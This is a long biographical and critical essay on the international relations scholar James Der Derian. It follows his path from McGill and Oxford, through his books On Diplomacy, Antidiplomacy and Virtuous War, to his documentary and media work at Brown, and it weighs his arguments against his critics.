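# James Der Derian: his career from Oxford to Sydney

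## Education and the Oxford doctorate under Hedley Bull

James Der Derian is an American scholar of international relations (IR). He holds the Michael Hintze Chair of International Security at the University of Sydney and directs its Centre for International Security Studies. His books and documentary films cover diplomacy, war, media and technology.

### From Montreal to Oxford

The reference entry *der Derian, James (Arthur)* gives his year of birth as 1955. His first degree was a B.A. in history and political science, with joint first class honours, from McGill University in Montreal, according to his University of Sydney staff profile, *James Der Derian*. The account of how he got from there to Oxford is his own. He told it humorously in February 2016, some four decades after the events, in an interview published by E-International Relations as *James Der Derian* (2016).

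Der Derian recalled that McGill was cheap because it did not yet charge foreigners higher fees. There he took every course taught by the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, which he said "profoundly shaped my future intellectual directions". Taylor published a long study of Hegel in 1975, and he argued in his essays that people who study society have to interpret what actions mean to those who perform them and cannot simply copy the natural sciences. Taylor's influence is plausible, since Hegel and interpretation are both prominent in Der Derian's first book.

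On the advice of the political scientist Peter Gourevitch, Der Derian took time off to hear the Harvard international relations scholar Stanley Hoffmann lecture at Sciences Po in Paris. By his account, he ended up apprenticed to a professional photographer. He also heard the philosopher Michel Foucault lecture at the Collège de France, and discovered the French theorist Paul Virilio through an exhibition of photographs of wartime bunkers, which ran in Paris in the winter of 1975–76. If he saw the exhibition and heard Foucault in the same winter, he probably heard the early 1976 lectures later published as *Society Must Be Defended*, which treat war as a model for understanding political power.

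After McGill, Der Derian met Hayward Alker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a pioneer of mathematical political science who wrote *Mathematics and Politics*, and "thought he was the guy". By his own account, he then picked up the wrong scholarship application and ended up at Oxford under Hedley Bull. The mistake thus took him to the best-known critic of such methods. The form was presumably for the Rhodes Scholarship, which he won. Because Rhodes Scholars are selected competitively, the mix-up can explain at most why he applied.

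Der Derian completed an M.Phil. and then a D.Phil. in international relations at Balliol College, and Bull supervised the doctorate. The Japanese Wikipedia entry, *ジェームズ・ダーデリアン*, dates the D.Phil. to 1983. The source is weak, but the date fits the Oxford lectureship that *der Derian, James (Arthur)* places in 1982–83.

### Bull and the English School

Around 1980 most international relations scholars worked in the United States, and realists dominated the debate. They held that states must pursue their own power or security because no government stands above them. Kenneth Waltz had just published the most austere version of this idea, *Theory of International Politics* (1979), in which the distribution of power among states explains the broad pattern of their behaviour and diplomats hardly matter. Other Americans, usually called behaviouralists, hoped to make the field a science with data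 sets and formal models.

Bull belonged to a smaller British circle that had little enthusiasm for either programme. Its members, including the historian Herbert Butterfield and the LSE scholar Martin Wight, met as the British Committee on the Theory of International Politics. Roy Jones coined the name "English School" only in 1981, in an article calling for the school's closure. A chapter of *System, Society and the World*, excerpted by E-International Relations, dates the school's first phase to about 1959–84 and notes that its members made little effort to spell out an approach, let alone a research method. A doctoral student in this circle inherited its questions but had considerable freedom in how to answer them.

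Bull was Australian. In Bell and Thatcher's *Remembering Hedley* (2008), his widow Mary Bull traces two of his lasting convictions to John Anderson, his philosophy teacher at Sydney: that an academic should accept no statement without question, and that any society is a collection of competing interests among which government has to find compromises. Bull's idea of international society resembles the second conviction, but without a government. He argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states form a society when they recognise some common interests and values, regard themselves as bound by common rules, and keep common institutions working. Even two hostile governments do this when they respect the immunity of each other's ambassadors.

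Bull named five institutions of international society: diplomacy, war, international law, the great powers and the balance of power. Scholars dispute their role in it. According to E-International Relations' *Is Hedley Bull’s Institution of Diplomacy Constitutive or Reflective of International Society?*, the Norwegian scholar Iver Neumann reads Bull as treating diplomacy as a reflection of a society that already exists, while Bull himself describes the institutions as integral to that society. The question matters for Der Derian, whose first book is about how diplomacy came to exist.

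Bull attacked "scientific" IR in a 1966 article, "International Theory: The Case for a Classical Approach". He argued that the field's most important questions, such as whether states form a society or when one may intervene in another, are partly moral and philosophical, and that neither proof nor measurement will settle them. Anyone who insists on strict standards of proof must therefore either stick to marginal questions or rely on judgement without admitting it. He complained that model-builders forget their starting assumptions, and that people who count cross-border mail and trade lump together things that differ in importance. He defended an approach that drew on history, philosophy and law and relied openly on judgement. Der Derian came to think that Bull had pushed this too far, but in his early work he sided with Bull.

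### The argument of *On Diplomacy*

Der Derian's *On Diplomacy: A Genealogy of Western Estrangement* came out in May 1987, two years after Bull's death. A month earlier, he had set out the theory behind it in *Mediating estrangement*, an article for the *Review of International Studies*. He later placed the article first in his selected essays, *Critical Practices in International Theory* (2009).

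Der Derian starts by noting that most of what scholars knew about diplomacy came from manuals by retired practitioners, from Abraham de Wicquefort in 1681 to Harold Nicolson in 1939. These men wanted to train novices in negotiation. They also served governments at the height of imperial power, and Der Derian suspects they therefore had no wish to examine a past that might unsettle the order they worked for. Realists had neglected the subject because they saw diplomacy as a mere reflection of power, which needed no theory of its own. Der Derian agrees that nobody can understand diplomacy without analysing power, but he argues that power alone cannot explain where diplomacy came from or why its forms changed.

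To fill the gap, Der Derian borrows the theory of alienation, the process by which something that belongs to people comes to confront them as foreign. In Feuerbach's account, people transfer their own best qualities to a God they have imagined. In Marx's, workers lose control of their productive activity, and with it their ties to nature, other people and themselves. Drawing on this tradition, Der Derian argues that an initial alienation breaks up some real or imagined solidarity and makes the people it separates strangers to one another. Because they still have to live with one another, they need mediation. His working definition of diplomacy is therefore a "mediation between estranged individuals, groups or entities".

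"Mediation" here has both its everyday meaning, a link or an intervention that reconciles, and a technical one from Hegel and Marx. In its simplest form, mediation is any activity that connects human powers to human needs, such as eating to satisfy hunger. Once people are alienated from their activity or its product, they need another kind of go-between, and the usual examples are God, the state and money. Such a go-between can itself become alienated, as when money stops being a means of getting what people want and becomes the thing they want. Marx called this a "mediation of a mediation".

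The book uses this apparatus to distinguish six forms of diplomacy, which overlap in time:

- *Mytho-diplomacy* mediates the estrangement of human beings from God. Augustine is its great theorist.
- *Proto-diplomacy* belongs to medieval Christendom, where popes and princes sent envoys within what they still regarded as a single Christian community.
- *Diplomacy* in the familiar sense mediates between sovereign states that recognise one another, through resident ambassadors and, later, foreign ministries.
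- *Anti-diplomacy* is the utopian hope of ending estrangement altogether by uniting humanity across borders. (In his 1992 book Der Derian gave the word a very different use, for spying, terror and high-speed war.)
- *Neo-diplomacy* is what revolutionaries practise once they hold a state, as in France after 1789, when they preach to all peoples and still have to bargain with kings.
- *Techno-diplomacy* is the modern form, in which communications technology and organised expertise take over much of the mediating.

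Der Derian illustrates his theory with the passage from Christendom to the states system. Christian teaching told people that they had fallen from an original state of unity. Christendom was one of the earliest Western answers to that loss, joining believers to God and, through God, to one another. In time the rulers of Europe became estranged from the papal state, which claimed to represent the whole, and in the process from each other. Their states then took Christendom's place as "alienated mediations" in Marx's sense. By analogy with money, the state had been a means of holding people together but became something they served for its own sake. Each state also faced other states as strangers, and in Der Derian's account ambassadors became the go-betweens, taking on a job that priests used to do.

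This gives Der Derian an account of how one international system turns into another, which Waltz's theory lacked. But a definition that covers all mediation between estranged "entities" excludes very little, and would count marriage counselling as diplomacy. Der Derian anticipated this objection and replied in a note to *Mediating estrangement* that fixing the essence of diplomacy in advance would defeat an enquiry into whether it has one. His evidence is narrower than his definition, because he set aside non-Western traditions such as Kautilya's *Arthashastra*, the ancient Indian treatise on statecraft, on the ground that the Western form was the one that spread across the world.

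### Bull's questions, Foucault's method

Der Derian took from Bull the central problem of how states that acknowledge no superior sustain any order among themselves. He also adopted Bull's notion of a diplomatic culture, the "common stock of ideas and values" that official representatives share. Writers in the school had used the vocabulary of alienation before him. *Mediating estrangement* cites in a note Bull's remark that the Third World is alienated from the Western states above all by their overwhelming power. The note also lists similar phrases from Wight and from Adam Watson, another member of the Committee, though none of the three had a theory of alienation in mind.

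Der Derian complained that Bull and the other classical writers never asked how the diplomatic culture had formed or how it kept its influence. They treated diplomacy as an exchange of accredited envoys and as good for international order, which he saw as a preference for the status quo. He thought the behaviouralists were at least as conservative. As partial evidence, he repeated a story that the Ford Foundation had renamed a "social" science proposal "behavioural" because its trustees might associate the word "social" with socialism. He called his own position "neo- or post-classical".

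To supply the missing history, Der Derian turned to genealogy, which traces the accidental and contested origins of practices now taken for granted. His model was Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). Nietzsche argued that punishment is much older than any of the purposes people now give for it, so its present justification is a poor guide to how it began. Foucault took up the method in the 1970s and put more weight on how institutions make certain conduct seem normal. A genealogist of diplomacy would question Nicolson's claim that "common sense is the essence of diplomacy" by asking whose common sense it was and which other ways of dealing with strangers it had displaced.

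It is unclear whether Der Derian can consistently combine Hegel and Marx with Nietzsche and Foucault. Theories of alienation usually describe an original unity, its loss and often a promised reunion, and genealogists distrust such narratives. The conflict is not fatal, because Der Derian puts "original" in quotation marks when he writes of the lost state of solidarity, and he is not committed to a reunion. Still, his sequence from mytho-diplomacy to techno-diplomacy reads more like Hegel than like a series of accidents.

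### Reception

The book reached mainstream readers quickly. Christopher Hill of the London School of Economics reviewed it for *International Affairs* in *On diplomacy* (1987), and the *Review of Politics* followed with *Diplomacy as Mediation of Alienation* (1989), a title that refers to the book's thesis rather than its history. Its standing among students of diplomacy then grew. *The English School on Diplomacy* (2006), a discussion paper from the Clingendael institute in the Netherlands, found that the school's interest in diplomacy was declining and named Der Derian's study as one of two, both written at the school's margins, that seemed to offer a way forward. For the book's thirtieth anniversary, the journal *New Perspectives* published a set of essays on it, including *The Making of a Classic*, in which Leira (2017) argued that it was a classic in the making.

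In a less celebratory piece in the same issue, *Poststructuralists also have a duty of methodological care* (2017), Neumann argued that the book's evidence can support claims about known Western history, but not about the future or the time before writing. This is a real limit on a theory that begins with a "primeval alienation of man". The later part of the story, from the medieval Church to the modern embassy, is much better supported.

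The definition has drawn a different objection. *Just greasing the wheels* groups Der Derian with other writers who see diplomacy as mediation, and calls this view incomplete. It adds that diplomats have described their profession this way for hundreds of years. The criticism is especially awkward for Der Derian because he had set out to look past the flattering picture in diplomats' own manuals, which includes the diplomat as go-between.

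## Massachusetts and the disputes over theory

### New York, Amherst and the prisons

Der Derian left Oxford "desperate to escape an academic life", as he told E-International Relations. He tried to make a living as a photojournalist in New York, failed, and took a job serving tea and cookies to students at Columbia University. The next semester Columbia hired him as an adjunct to teach them diplomacy. His time as a photojournalist must have been short, because *der Derian, James (Arthur)* records that he lectured at Oxford until 1983 and at Columbia in 1984.

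Also in 1984 he joined the political science department of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he later had tenure. He remembered two political theorists there, Jean Elshtain and William Connolly, as the "best intellectual and collegial yin-yang" anyone could hope for. Elshtain was working on women and war, and later wrote a book about Augustine. Connolly used Nietzsche and Foucault to argue for a democracy that makes room for deep disagreement. Connolly left for Johns Hopkins in 1985, but he and Elshtain both contributed to the book that made Der Derian known as a poststructuralist.

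In his first year at Amherst, Der Derian swapped his still camera for a video camera and started a public-access television programme on world events. This was probably *Great Decisions*, the radio and television series he produced and moderated on college and community networks from 1985 to 1990. He also took the video camera on research trips, long before he made documentaries.

From 1986 to 1991 he also taught in the state prisons at Gardner and Lancaster. He recalled that his students there were "flattered but also befuddled" to learn how much importance IR scholars gave the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this puzzle, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Scholars use the dilemma, which Der Derian calls a "tired metaphor", to explain why two states keep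 arming when both would be safer if neither did.

He spent two periods away from Amherst, as a senior research fellow at the University of Southern California in 1988 and as a visiting scholar at MIT in 1991–92. Hayward Alker was still teaching at MIT when Der Derian finally got there, about a decade after the mix-up over the scholarship form.

### What the poststructuralists were against

Poststructuralists criticized mainstream IR for fixing in advance what states are and what they want, as the Prisoner's Dilemma does with its players. Waltz assumed that states already exist as separate units and want above all to survive, and most American scholars then tested hypotheses about what such states do. Poststructuralists asked how people had come to treat states, borders and threats as plain facts, and what part language and expert knowledge had played in this.

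Poststructuralists conclude that scholars take part in the politics they describe. When a government calls an armed group "terrorists", for example, its officials can hardly negotiate with the group, so police and soldiers deal with it instead. A scholar who counts terrorist attacks has accepted the government's classification before collecting any data. Poststructuralists agreed much less on other matters, and Der Derian noted as early as 1988 that "poststructuralism" had become a "sponge" word for a variety of approaches.

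In 1989 he and Michael Shapiro, a political theorist at the University of Hawaii, gathered some of these writers in *International/Intertextual Relations*. "Intertextuality" is Julia Kristeva's term for the way a text gets its meaning from other texts. In world politics this means that strategic doctrines, news reports and thrillers borrow from one another, and a scholar who reads only the doctrine will miss part of what makes it persuasive. Der Derian used the example of Dan Quayle, the American vice-president from 1989 to 1993, who had cited a Tom Clancy novel in support of space weapons. The contributors read sovereignty, terrorism, strategic culture and the psychology of war in this way, using methods from genealogy to feminist psychoanalysis.

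Nicholas Onuf published a rival challenge to the field, *World of Our Making*, in the same year. Looking back in *Intertextual Relations (2009)*, he called Der Derian and Shapiro's volume the most openly defiant of three such books from 1989. Its contributors, he wrote, handled their French sources with great fluency "and not just a little flamboyance". He also noted that nearly half of them were political theorists, and that Wittgenstein and Thomas Kuhn were conspicuously absent. The other two books, his own and Friedrich Kratochwil's, became founding texts of constructivism, which holds that states' identities and interests are social creations. Constructivism became one of the standard approaches in IR, but poststructuralism never did in the United States. One likely reason is that many constructivists kept the ordinary standards of social-scientific evidence.

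Mainstream scholars wanted everyone to meet those standards. Robert Keohane, a leading American theorist of international institutions, told the critics in 1988 that they would stay on the margins until they had a research programme and had produced studies from it. Krause Dornelles (2010), a sympathetic reader, argues in *Postmodernism and IR* that postmodernism began to have a serious impact on the field with the 1989 volume, but considers its contribution weak and recommends building an overarching theory of global politics on Foucault. Der Derian had already disclaimed any general poststructuralist theory of IR at the start of his next book, because distrust of such theories was part of poststructuralism.

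### Simulation and surveillance

Der Derian instead studied new kinds of power, in a 1990 article, "The (S)pace of International Relations", and in *Antidiplomacy: Spies, Terror, Speed, and War* (1992). IR scholars were used to power that they could locate and count, such as tanks, territory and trade. He argued that simulation, surveillance and speed work through images and signals and depend more on timing than on place, so conventional methods tend to miss them. He called the result antidiplomacy because these practices increasingly replace envoys in dealings between estranged states, but involve no negotiation.

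Simulation covers war games, computer models, training exercises and staged displays of force. The French theorist Jean Baudrillard had argued that a model can come to replace the thing it represents. In Der Derian's version, governments and armed forces respond to their model of an opponent and stop checking what the opponent is doing.

His example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's radar system correctly recorded the Airbus as climbing, but crew members reported a fighter descending towards them. Der Derian pointed out that the crew had trained for months on simulated battles, none of which included a civilian airliner, and that they mistook a real one for the attack they had rehearsed.

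The US Navy's investigation gives Der Derian some support. It suggested that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit a scenario they expected, which it called "scenario fulfillment". But the *Vincennes* was also in a gunfight with Iranian boats, its radio warnings to the aircraft had gone unanswered, and a crew member had wrongly identified the aircraft's signal as military. A crew with no simulator training might have made the same mistake under these conditions. The case shows that rehearsal can shape what people see, but not that it was the decisive cause of the mistake.

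Der Derian wrote for general readers as well as scholars. The biographical note for the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Review Lecture 2010* (2010) lists the *New York Times*, the *Nation* and *Wired* among his outlets. In a 1994 *Wired* article, which Elon University quotes in its collection of early predictions about the internet, he forecast that a "simulation of superiority" would replace the nuclear balance of terror. He argued that the US Army's digital technology, like the bomb, "does not necessarily have to work to be effective", because an adversary only has to believe that it would work.

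Surveillance in this argument means the continuous watching of other states by satellite and electronic interception. Der Derian borrowed from Foucault's account of the model prison, where inmates behave because a guard may be looking at any moment. States that know they are being watched also adjust their conduct. But satellites show missiles much better than they show intentions, and an anxious government can read almost anything they pick up as a threat. Der Derian used the term "cyberparanoia" for this condition, in which better surveillance technology leaves a state more estranged from those it watches.

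This underrates how much surveillance helped diplomacy. The American and Soviet governments could sign arms control treaties in the 1970s largely because each could count the other's launchers from space, and in those treaties they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

### Speed and Paul Virilio

Der Derian took his ideas about speed from Paul Virilio, whose photographs of bunkers he had come across in Paris as a student. Virilio was born in 1932 and liked to say that war had been his university. As a boy in Nantes, he heard on the radio that the Germans had reached Orléans and, almost at once, heard tanks outside his window. He became an urbanist and professor of architecture. The Philosophical Salon's *Pure Jet Lag* notes that he wrote about power through armies and machines, while Foucault and Derrida wrote about it through language or sexuality.

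In *Speed and Politics* (1977), Virilio argued that the faster side controls the slower one, and that as weapons and messages become almost instantaneous, control of time matters more than control of territory. He called this a shift from geopolitics to "chronopolitics". A standard illustration is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when, by Virilio's reckoning, Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to cut American warning of an attack from fifteen minutes to thirty seconds. A president with thirty seconds cannot consult an ally or send an envoy, and must either decide in advance or leave the decision to a machine.

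Diplomacy held up better in that crisis than the theory would suggest. After Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles, he and Khrushchev bargained for about six days, largely by letter. The slowness of their messages alarmed them so much that they set up a direct line the following year, speeding up diplomacy in response to faster weapons. Still, the direct line supports Der Derian's more modest claim that speed changes what diplomats need in order to do their job.

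He also applied the idea to his own profession. Der Derian (2004), in *9/11 and Its Consequences for the Discipline*, wrote that the pace of world politics "leaves most IR scholars in the dust" because by the time they have collected data and tested propositions, the moment has passed. This is a fair complaint about advice on a crisis under way, but it has little force against research on why wars start or how long peace agreements last, where a few years' delay does no harm. The complaint helps explain why he wrote about current events and later turned to film.

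Der Derian edited *The Virilio Reader* (1998), which helped bring Virilio to English-speaking students. He has nonetheless called Virilio's pronouncements hyperbolic and some of his rhetoric superficial. Douglas Kellner goes further in *Virilio, War, and Technology* and finds Virilio so negative about technology that he verges on technophobia. This charge applies less to Der Derian, who enjoys gadgets and used television and video while criticising what armies did with them.

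### Terror and the Gulf War

*Antidiplomacy* applies these ideas to terrorism and to the 1991 war against Iraq. A state at war threatens particular places, but terrorists with live television coverage can frighten people everywhere at once, so Der Derian locates their power in time. He reads terrorism as a staged crisis of the state's legitimacy, and counter-terrorism as the state's staged reply, meant to show that it can still protect its citizens. Both sides need an audience but don't need to speak to each other.

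Der Derian called the Gulf War the first "cyberwar", which he defined, in a passage that Nideffer quotes, as a "technologically generated, televisually linked, and strategically gamed form of violence". The term now refers to computer attacks. Viewers watched pictures from the noses of bombs as they might watch a video game, and they did not see the dead. President George H. W. Bush boasted that the country had kicked its "Vietnam syndrome". Der Derian responded by describing a "Gulf War syndrome", a compulsion to find and destroy weaker enemies to prove that the United States still led the world after the Cold War.

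The diagnosis is too neat for 1991, since Iraq really had invaded and annexed Kuwait. But Der Derian never doubted that the war was real, so he avoided the problem Baudrillard created for himself by claiming in his essays that it would not, and did not, take place. Der Derian wrote that even if the new world order's architects built it out of simulations, its effects on weaker states would be "all too real". His warning that clean pictures make war easier to accept does not depend on the syndrome, and it became the core of his later work on virtuous war.

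Der Derian's evidence is thinnest on espionage, where the public record was scanty. He supplemented that record with spy novels, arguing that intelligence officers and novelists draw on each other's work. Quayle's use of Clancy shows that they sometimes do. But novels are poor evidence of what intelligence agencies do, although they are good evidence of what officials and voters imagine about spying.

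### The theory wars

Stephen Walt, a realist, warned security scholars in 1991 against the postmodern approach, which he called "prolix and self-indulgent". Jef Huysmans judged Der Derian's prose more kindly in a 1997 essay for a collection on IR theorists that Neumann co-edited. He found reading it "a bit of a rough ride", a pastiche of cartoons, Disneyland, CIA reports, spy novels and theory that gives the reader no relief until the text ends. He compared the experience to looking at photographs. He then set the style aside to present a "heavy", more scholarly Der Derian. In Huysmans's reading, Der Derian had been studying how estranged parties deal with one another since his first book, and wanted to make it possible to live with difference.

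The reconstruction is persuasive, but the need for it counts against Der Derian's writing. His style suits his subject, because hurrying readers from image to image gives them some idea of what he thinks the media do to citizens, but it also makes his claims hard to check. *Antidiplomacy* never precisely defines its title term, which covers satellites, hostage-taking and bomb-camera footage and is nearly as broad as "mediation" in his first book.

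In *Revisiting the ‘third debate’ (part I)* (*Review of International Studies*, 2010), Blair accepts many of the mainstream's complaints about poststructuralist IR but asks whether its "dissident" authors understood the philosophers they relied on. Blair's main example is Foucault's idea that power and knowledge produce each other. Foucault developed it by studying specific objects, above all the prison, where the routines of confinement produced a science of the criminal that then justified those routines. Blair argues that IR scholars interpreted the idea poorly and need to return to it with a clear object of study.

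Blair criticizes the whole group, citing Der Derian's 1990 article on speed among other works, but the criticism applies to some of Der Derian's writing more than the rest. The 1990 article covers most of modern warfare and would benefit from a narrower subject. *On Diplomacy* and the analysis of the *Vincennes* are both more narrowly focused.

In a 2016 interview with E-International Relations, Der Derian defended his way of working without naming either critic. He agreed with Roland Barthes that method is the spectacle in a text, and that some is fine but too much overpowers the rest. He cited Foucault's advice to play the jester rather than the priest when academics start policing one another. He said he had wanted to open up space for different views, and that events moved so fast that he was always trying to catch up. He admitted that his side had been "dishing it out as well", though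 "we always punched up, not down", and he accused opponents on the left of wilful misreadings. This explains his style well enough but doesn't answer Blair, whose complaint is about how the poststructuralists read Foucault.

He said that in the 1990s many good critical thinkers decided the fight was not worth it. His most serious claim was that others "were not hired, promoted or even forced out" through confidential referees' reports. Robert Crawford had called such claims a "myth of marginalization" in 2000, and he listed Der Derian among ten or so prominent dissidents who published in leading journals and led "ostensibly normal academic lives". Der Derian's 1990 article, for example, appeared in a special issue on "the language of exile" in *International Studies Quarterly*, the flagship journal of the field's main professional association.

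Hamati-Ataya (2011), in *Contemporary “Dissidence” in American IR*, objected that most of the people on Crawford's list worked outside the United States, where the mainstream was weaker. That objection does not apply to Der Derian, an American who had tenure at an American university. In 2008, Hamati-Ataya also sent a questionnaire to about 1,000 IR scholars at American institutions. Of the 104 who completed it, only 12 called themselves dissidents. They were older than the other respondents, and Hamati-Ataya found that self-declared dissidents were better established than younger colleagues who did unconventional work without claiming the label.

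This fits Crawford's picture of comfortable rebels, but a survey of people with academic posts leaves out anyone who lost a post or never got one, and outsiders cannot read confidential referees' reports. Der Derian's account of what happened to others is plausible but unproven on the public evidence. He did not suffer that fate himself, and he left his tenured post for Brown University by choice.

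## Brown University, virtuous war and documentary film

### The move to the Watson Institute

Der Derian's 1994 *Wired* article on the US Army's digital technology led to his move to Brown. Schwartzapfel (2010) reported in *Hearts & Minds*, a profile for Brown's alumni magazine, that the article caught the attention of Thomas Biersteker, then director of the university's Watson Institute for International Studies. Biersteker offered him seed money for a project on international relations and information technology, and Der Derian gave up tenure at Amherst to become a research professor. He told E-International Relations that Watson was "the closest thing ever to an academic-practitioner nirvana", partly because it valued documentary films as highly as journal articles.

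Der Derian's move from Amherst to Brown took several years. Brown University's press release *Virtual war* (1999) lists him as both a research professor at Watson and a professor at Amherst, and he still listed both posts in a 2003 article. He probably gave up tenure around July 2004, when he became director of Watson's Global Security Program.

He was already running the Information Technology, War, and Peace Project. Brown University's *Watson Institute To Present Symposium, Exhibit on Global Networks* (2004) announced the project's September symposium on terrorism, computer viruses and pandemics as dangers of interconnection. The Ford Foundation and Cisco Systems were among the funders.

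At the Global Security Program he developed the Global Security Matrix, a website on which experts and students ranked threats to people, nations, transnational networks and global society. According to Brown University's *Global Security Matrix Launched as Tool to Assess Threats* (2006), participants in the early rankings placed resource conflicts and the environment among the worst threats, while politicians and the press were preoccupied with terrorism. The matrix was a good teaching device but a weak measure of danger, since it recorded only what its chosen participants worried about.

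The Carnegie Corporation of New York helped pay for the matrix. The American Academy in Berlin lists two Carnegie grants to Der Derian, for "Beyond Terror: Creating a New Global Security Agenda" (2006–08) and "Innovating Global Security and Global Media in the Twenty-First Century" (2008–10). By the time of the second grant, film had become a large part of his work. His Global Media Project produced documentaries, housed Christopher Lydon's radio programme *Open Source*, and offered a seminar in which students made a short film at the end of each semester.

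Der Derian won a Berlin Prize in June 2010 and took it up at the American Academy early in 2011 as Bosch Fellow in Public Policy. The Brown Daily Herald's *Award will fund prof's research, e-book* (2010) described his research subject as the Human Terrain System, the US Army programme at the centre of his third film. He had just finished that film, but thought a combination of media could treat the subject more fully than film alone.

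### Virtuous war

Der Derian's main book of these years was *Virtuous War: Mapping the Military-Industrial-Media-Entertainment Network* (2001; second edition 2009). *Virtuous War/Virtual Theory*, an article in *International Affairs* (Der Derian, 2000), had already set out the argument. Virtuous war combines a technical capability with an ethical imperative "to threaten and, if necessary, actualize violence from a distance", with few or no casualties on the side that does so. The name is a pun on "virtual" and "virtuous", which both once referred to an inherent power with moral weight, before "virtual" became a neutral technical word. Der Derian thought the United States was joining the two meanings again by using simulation, surveillance and precision weapons for declared moral ends such as spreading democracy.

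To show that the stronger side loses few lives in such wars, Der Derian listed its deaths from three conflicts. The 1991 Gulf War killed 270 Americans, more than half of them in accidents. The 1993 raid in Mogadishu killed 18 Americans, and NATO lost nobody in combat over Kosovo in 1999. He suspected that most people who knew these figures did not know how many had died on the other side.

Der Derian thought virtuous war was easier to start because voters who expect few of their own soldiers to die lose one of the strongest reasons to oppose a war, and a humanitarian purpose gives them a reason to support it. Clean television pictures, which he had already criticized in coverage of the Gulf War, hide the dead from voters. Soldiers who train on simulators run a related risk, because in a simulation "one learns how to kill but not to take responsibility for it".

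Der Derian went further and suggested that simulated killing could split the personality of people already disposed to violence. He named Slobodan Milošević, the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh and Eric Harris, one of the Columbine school killers. He gave no evidence that simulation had affected any of them, and it is hard to see how it could explain Milošević.

#### The network and the war games

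President Eisenhower warned in 1961 that a "military-industrial complex" might gain unwarranted influence over policy. Der Derian added the media and entertainment industries and called the result the military-industrial-media-entertainment network, or MIME-NET. Marines trained in teams of four on the video game *Doom*, and simulations built for fighter pilots were also used for the special effects in *Independence Day*. The Pentagon and Hollywood were also setting up a $40 million-plus Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California, where military gamers and studio artists would work together.

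Der Derian acknowledged that war and civilian industry had long borrowed from each other. His grandfather had worked at Ford's River Rouge plant, which owed much to the Royal Navy's methods for mass-producing cannon. But he considered it new that the same tools were used to produce, represent and fight war. A pilot could rehearse a mission on a screen, fly it using a similar one, and appear on the evening news in footage from the aircraft's camera.

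The article drew on seven years of visits to places where the armed forces rehearsed. The visits began at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, where the Army was testing digital equipment in an exercise called Desert Hammer VI. Every soldier and weapon carried laser sensors. Der Derian spent most of the first morning looking at distant dust trails and could not tell whether the equipment was working. He later watched linked tank simulators at Fort Knox and saw the First Armored Division rehearse its Bosnian peacekeeping mission at Hohenfels, Germany. He also interviewed General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in the Kosovo war, the day before Clark retired from the army.

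Der Derian carried small paperbacks by Baudrillard, Deleuze and Virilio in his back pocket, and found that they sometimes got soldiers talking more freely than an official interview would. He also met what he called "mud soldiers", who did not believe in the new technology and were resisting the "virtuous warriors" inside their own services.

#### Objections

Brown Alumni Magazine's *Becoming Virtual* (2007) reports that at a conference Der Derian organized at Brown in November 1999, the writer Michael Ignatieff described the Kosovo war as "hollowed out" and "emptied of meaning" because the West had risked so little. William Nash, a retired major general, objected sharply. He granted that film of a bomb going down an air shaft looks like a video game, but said that people in the bunker die "with all the agony of the Middle Ages" and that "It is not virtual. It is real."

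Nash's reply is a stronger objection to Ignatieff than to Der Derian, who wrote that virtuous war is "still about killing". Another speaker, Michael Macedonia, chief scientist of the Army's simulation command, raised a harder problem for Der Derian. He recalled General Norman Schwarzkopf in Tampa during the Gulf War with a telephone in each hand. Colin Powell was on one, while also on the line to President Bush, and a Navy captain was on the other, asking whether to blow up an Iraqi ship that was running the blockade. They decided to spare the ship. In this case, fast communication let senior people intervene and prevent violence.

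Der Derian's cases also fit his definition unevenly. Kosovo fits well, but in Mogadishu American soldiers fought on foot in the streets for hours, and their deaths hastened the withdrawal from Somalia. If 18 deaths could end a mission, the expectation of bloodless war may also make governments more reluctant to use force. The United States had the same technology in 1994 but stayed out of Rwanda.

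Der Derian showed that soldiers and studios shared tools, people and money, but the influence of this network on decisions is not well documented. He did not show that any president went to war because of it, and his visits to training grounds could not have settled the question.

### The discipline after 11 September

He found a new case to study in the attacks of 2001 and the invasion of Iraq. In the 2003 article he called the coming war with Iraq "a stupid game" that would waste lives, resources and American standing. He asked in his 2004 essay on the consequences of 9/11 for international relations why so few American scholars had opposed the war.

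Der Derian found that opposition to the war came largely from critical theorists and realists. John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt had argued publicly that the war was unnecessary. He wrote that liberals such as Joseph Nye, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Ignatieff debated the war's legality and legitimacy but did not oppose it. This put Der Derian on the same side as Walt, who had dismissed postmodern security studies as self-indulgent twelve years earlier. Der Derian credited the realists with weighing means against ends but still thought they took the state and human nature too much for granted.

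He blamed the silence on patriotism, trauma and intimidation, and on social scientists who preferred to wait for more data. His evidence was mostly personal. Days after the invasion began, he criticized the closeness of the military and the media at a conference in North Carolina, where about twenty officers from Fort Bragg were in the audience. One advised him to leave by another door because a friend wanted "a piece of" him. Several academics apologized to him afterwards, but none had defended him during the session. At the International Studies Association's meeting in Portland, he and about three dozen colleagues protested in the hotel lobby with tape over their mouths. These episodes show that dissent could be unpleasant, but they are too few to establish what most IR scholars thought.

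The best part of the essay is a close reading of the Bush administration's *National Security Strategy* of 2002. Its opening paragraph describes American strength as unequalled and then promises to promote a "balance of power". Der Derian pointed out that for the eighteenth-century jurist Vattel, a balance of power meant that no single state could lay down the law to the others. The administration used the phrase to mean nearly the opposite. He also criticized as a "blank check" its claim to a right to strike first even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. But he saw some continuity between Bush and Clinton, whose strategy had already tied American security to the spread of democracy, and he thought liberal interventionists had prepared the ground for the Iraq war.

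Der Derian saw Iraq as a full-scale virtuous war, after earlier examples in the Balkans and Afghanistan. The 2003 invasion fits the description, with its precision bombing, light ground forces and promise of liberation, but the occupation fits it badly because it killed thousands of American soldiers, most of them at close range by roadside bombs and small arms. Der Derian could reply that the planners had failed to simulate the occupation, and he did write that events had departed from the plan.

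Der Derian offered "virtual theory" as a way for scholars to keep up. It was to be "thin on explanation and thick on description", and to focus more on consequences than causes. This fits poorly with his own thesis that technology makes wars easier to start, which is a claim about causes. The next article in the same journal issue was "New Research Agenda? Yes. New Paradigm? No" by Charles Kupchan, a scholar of American foreign policy whom Der Derian described as closer to the centres of power.

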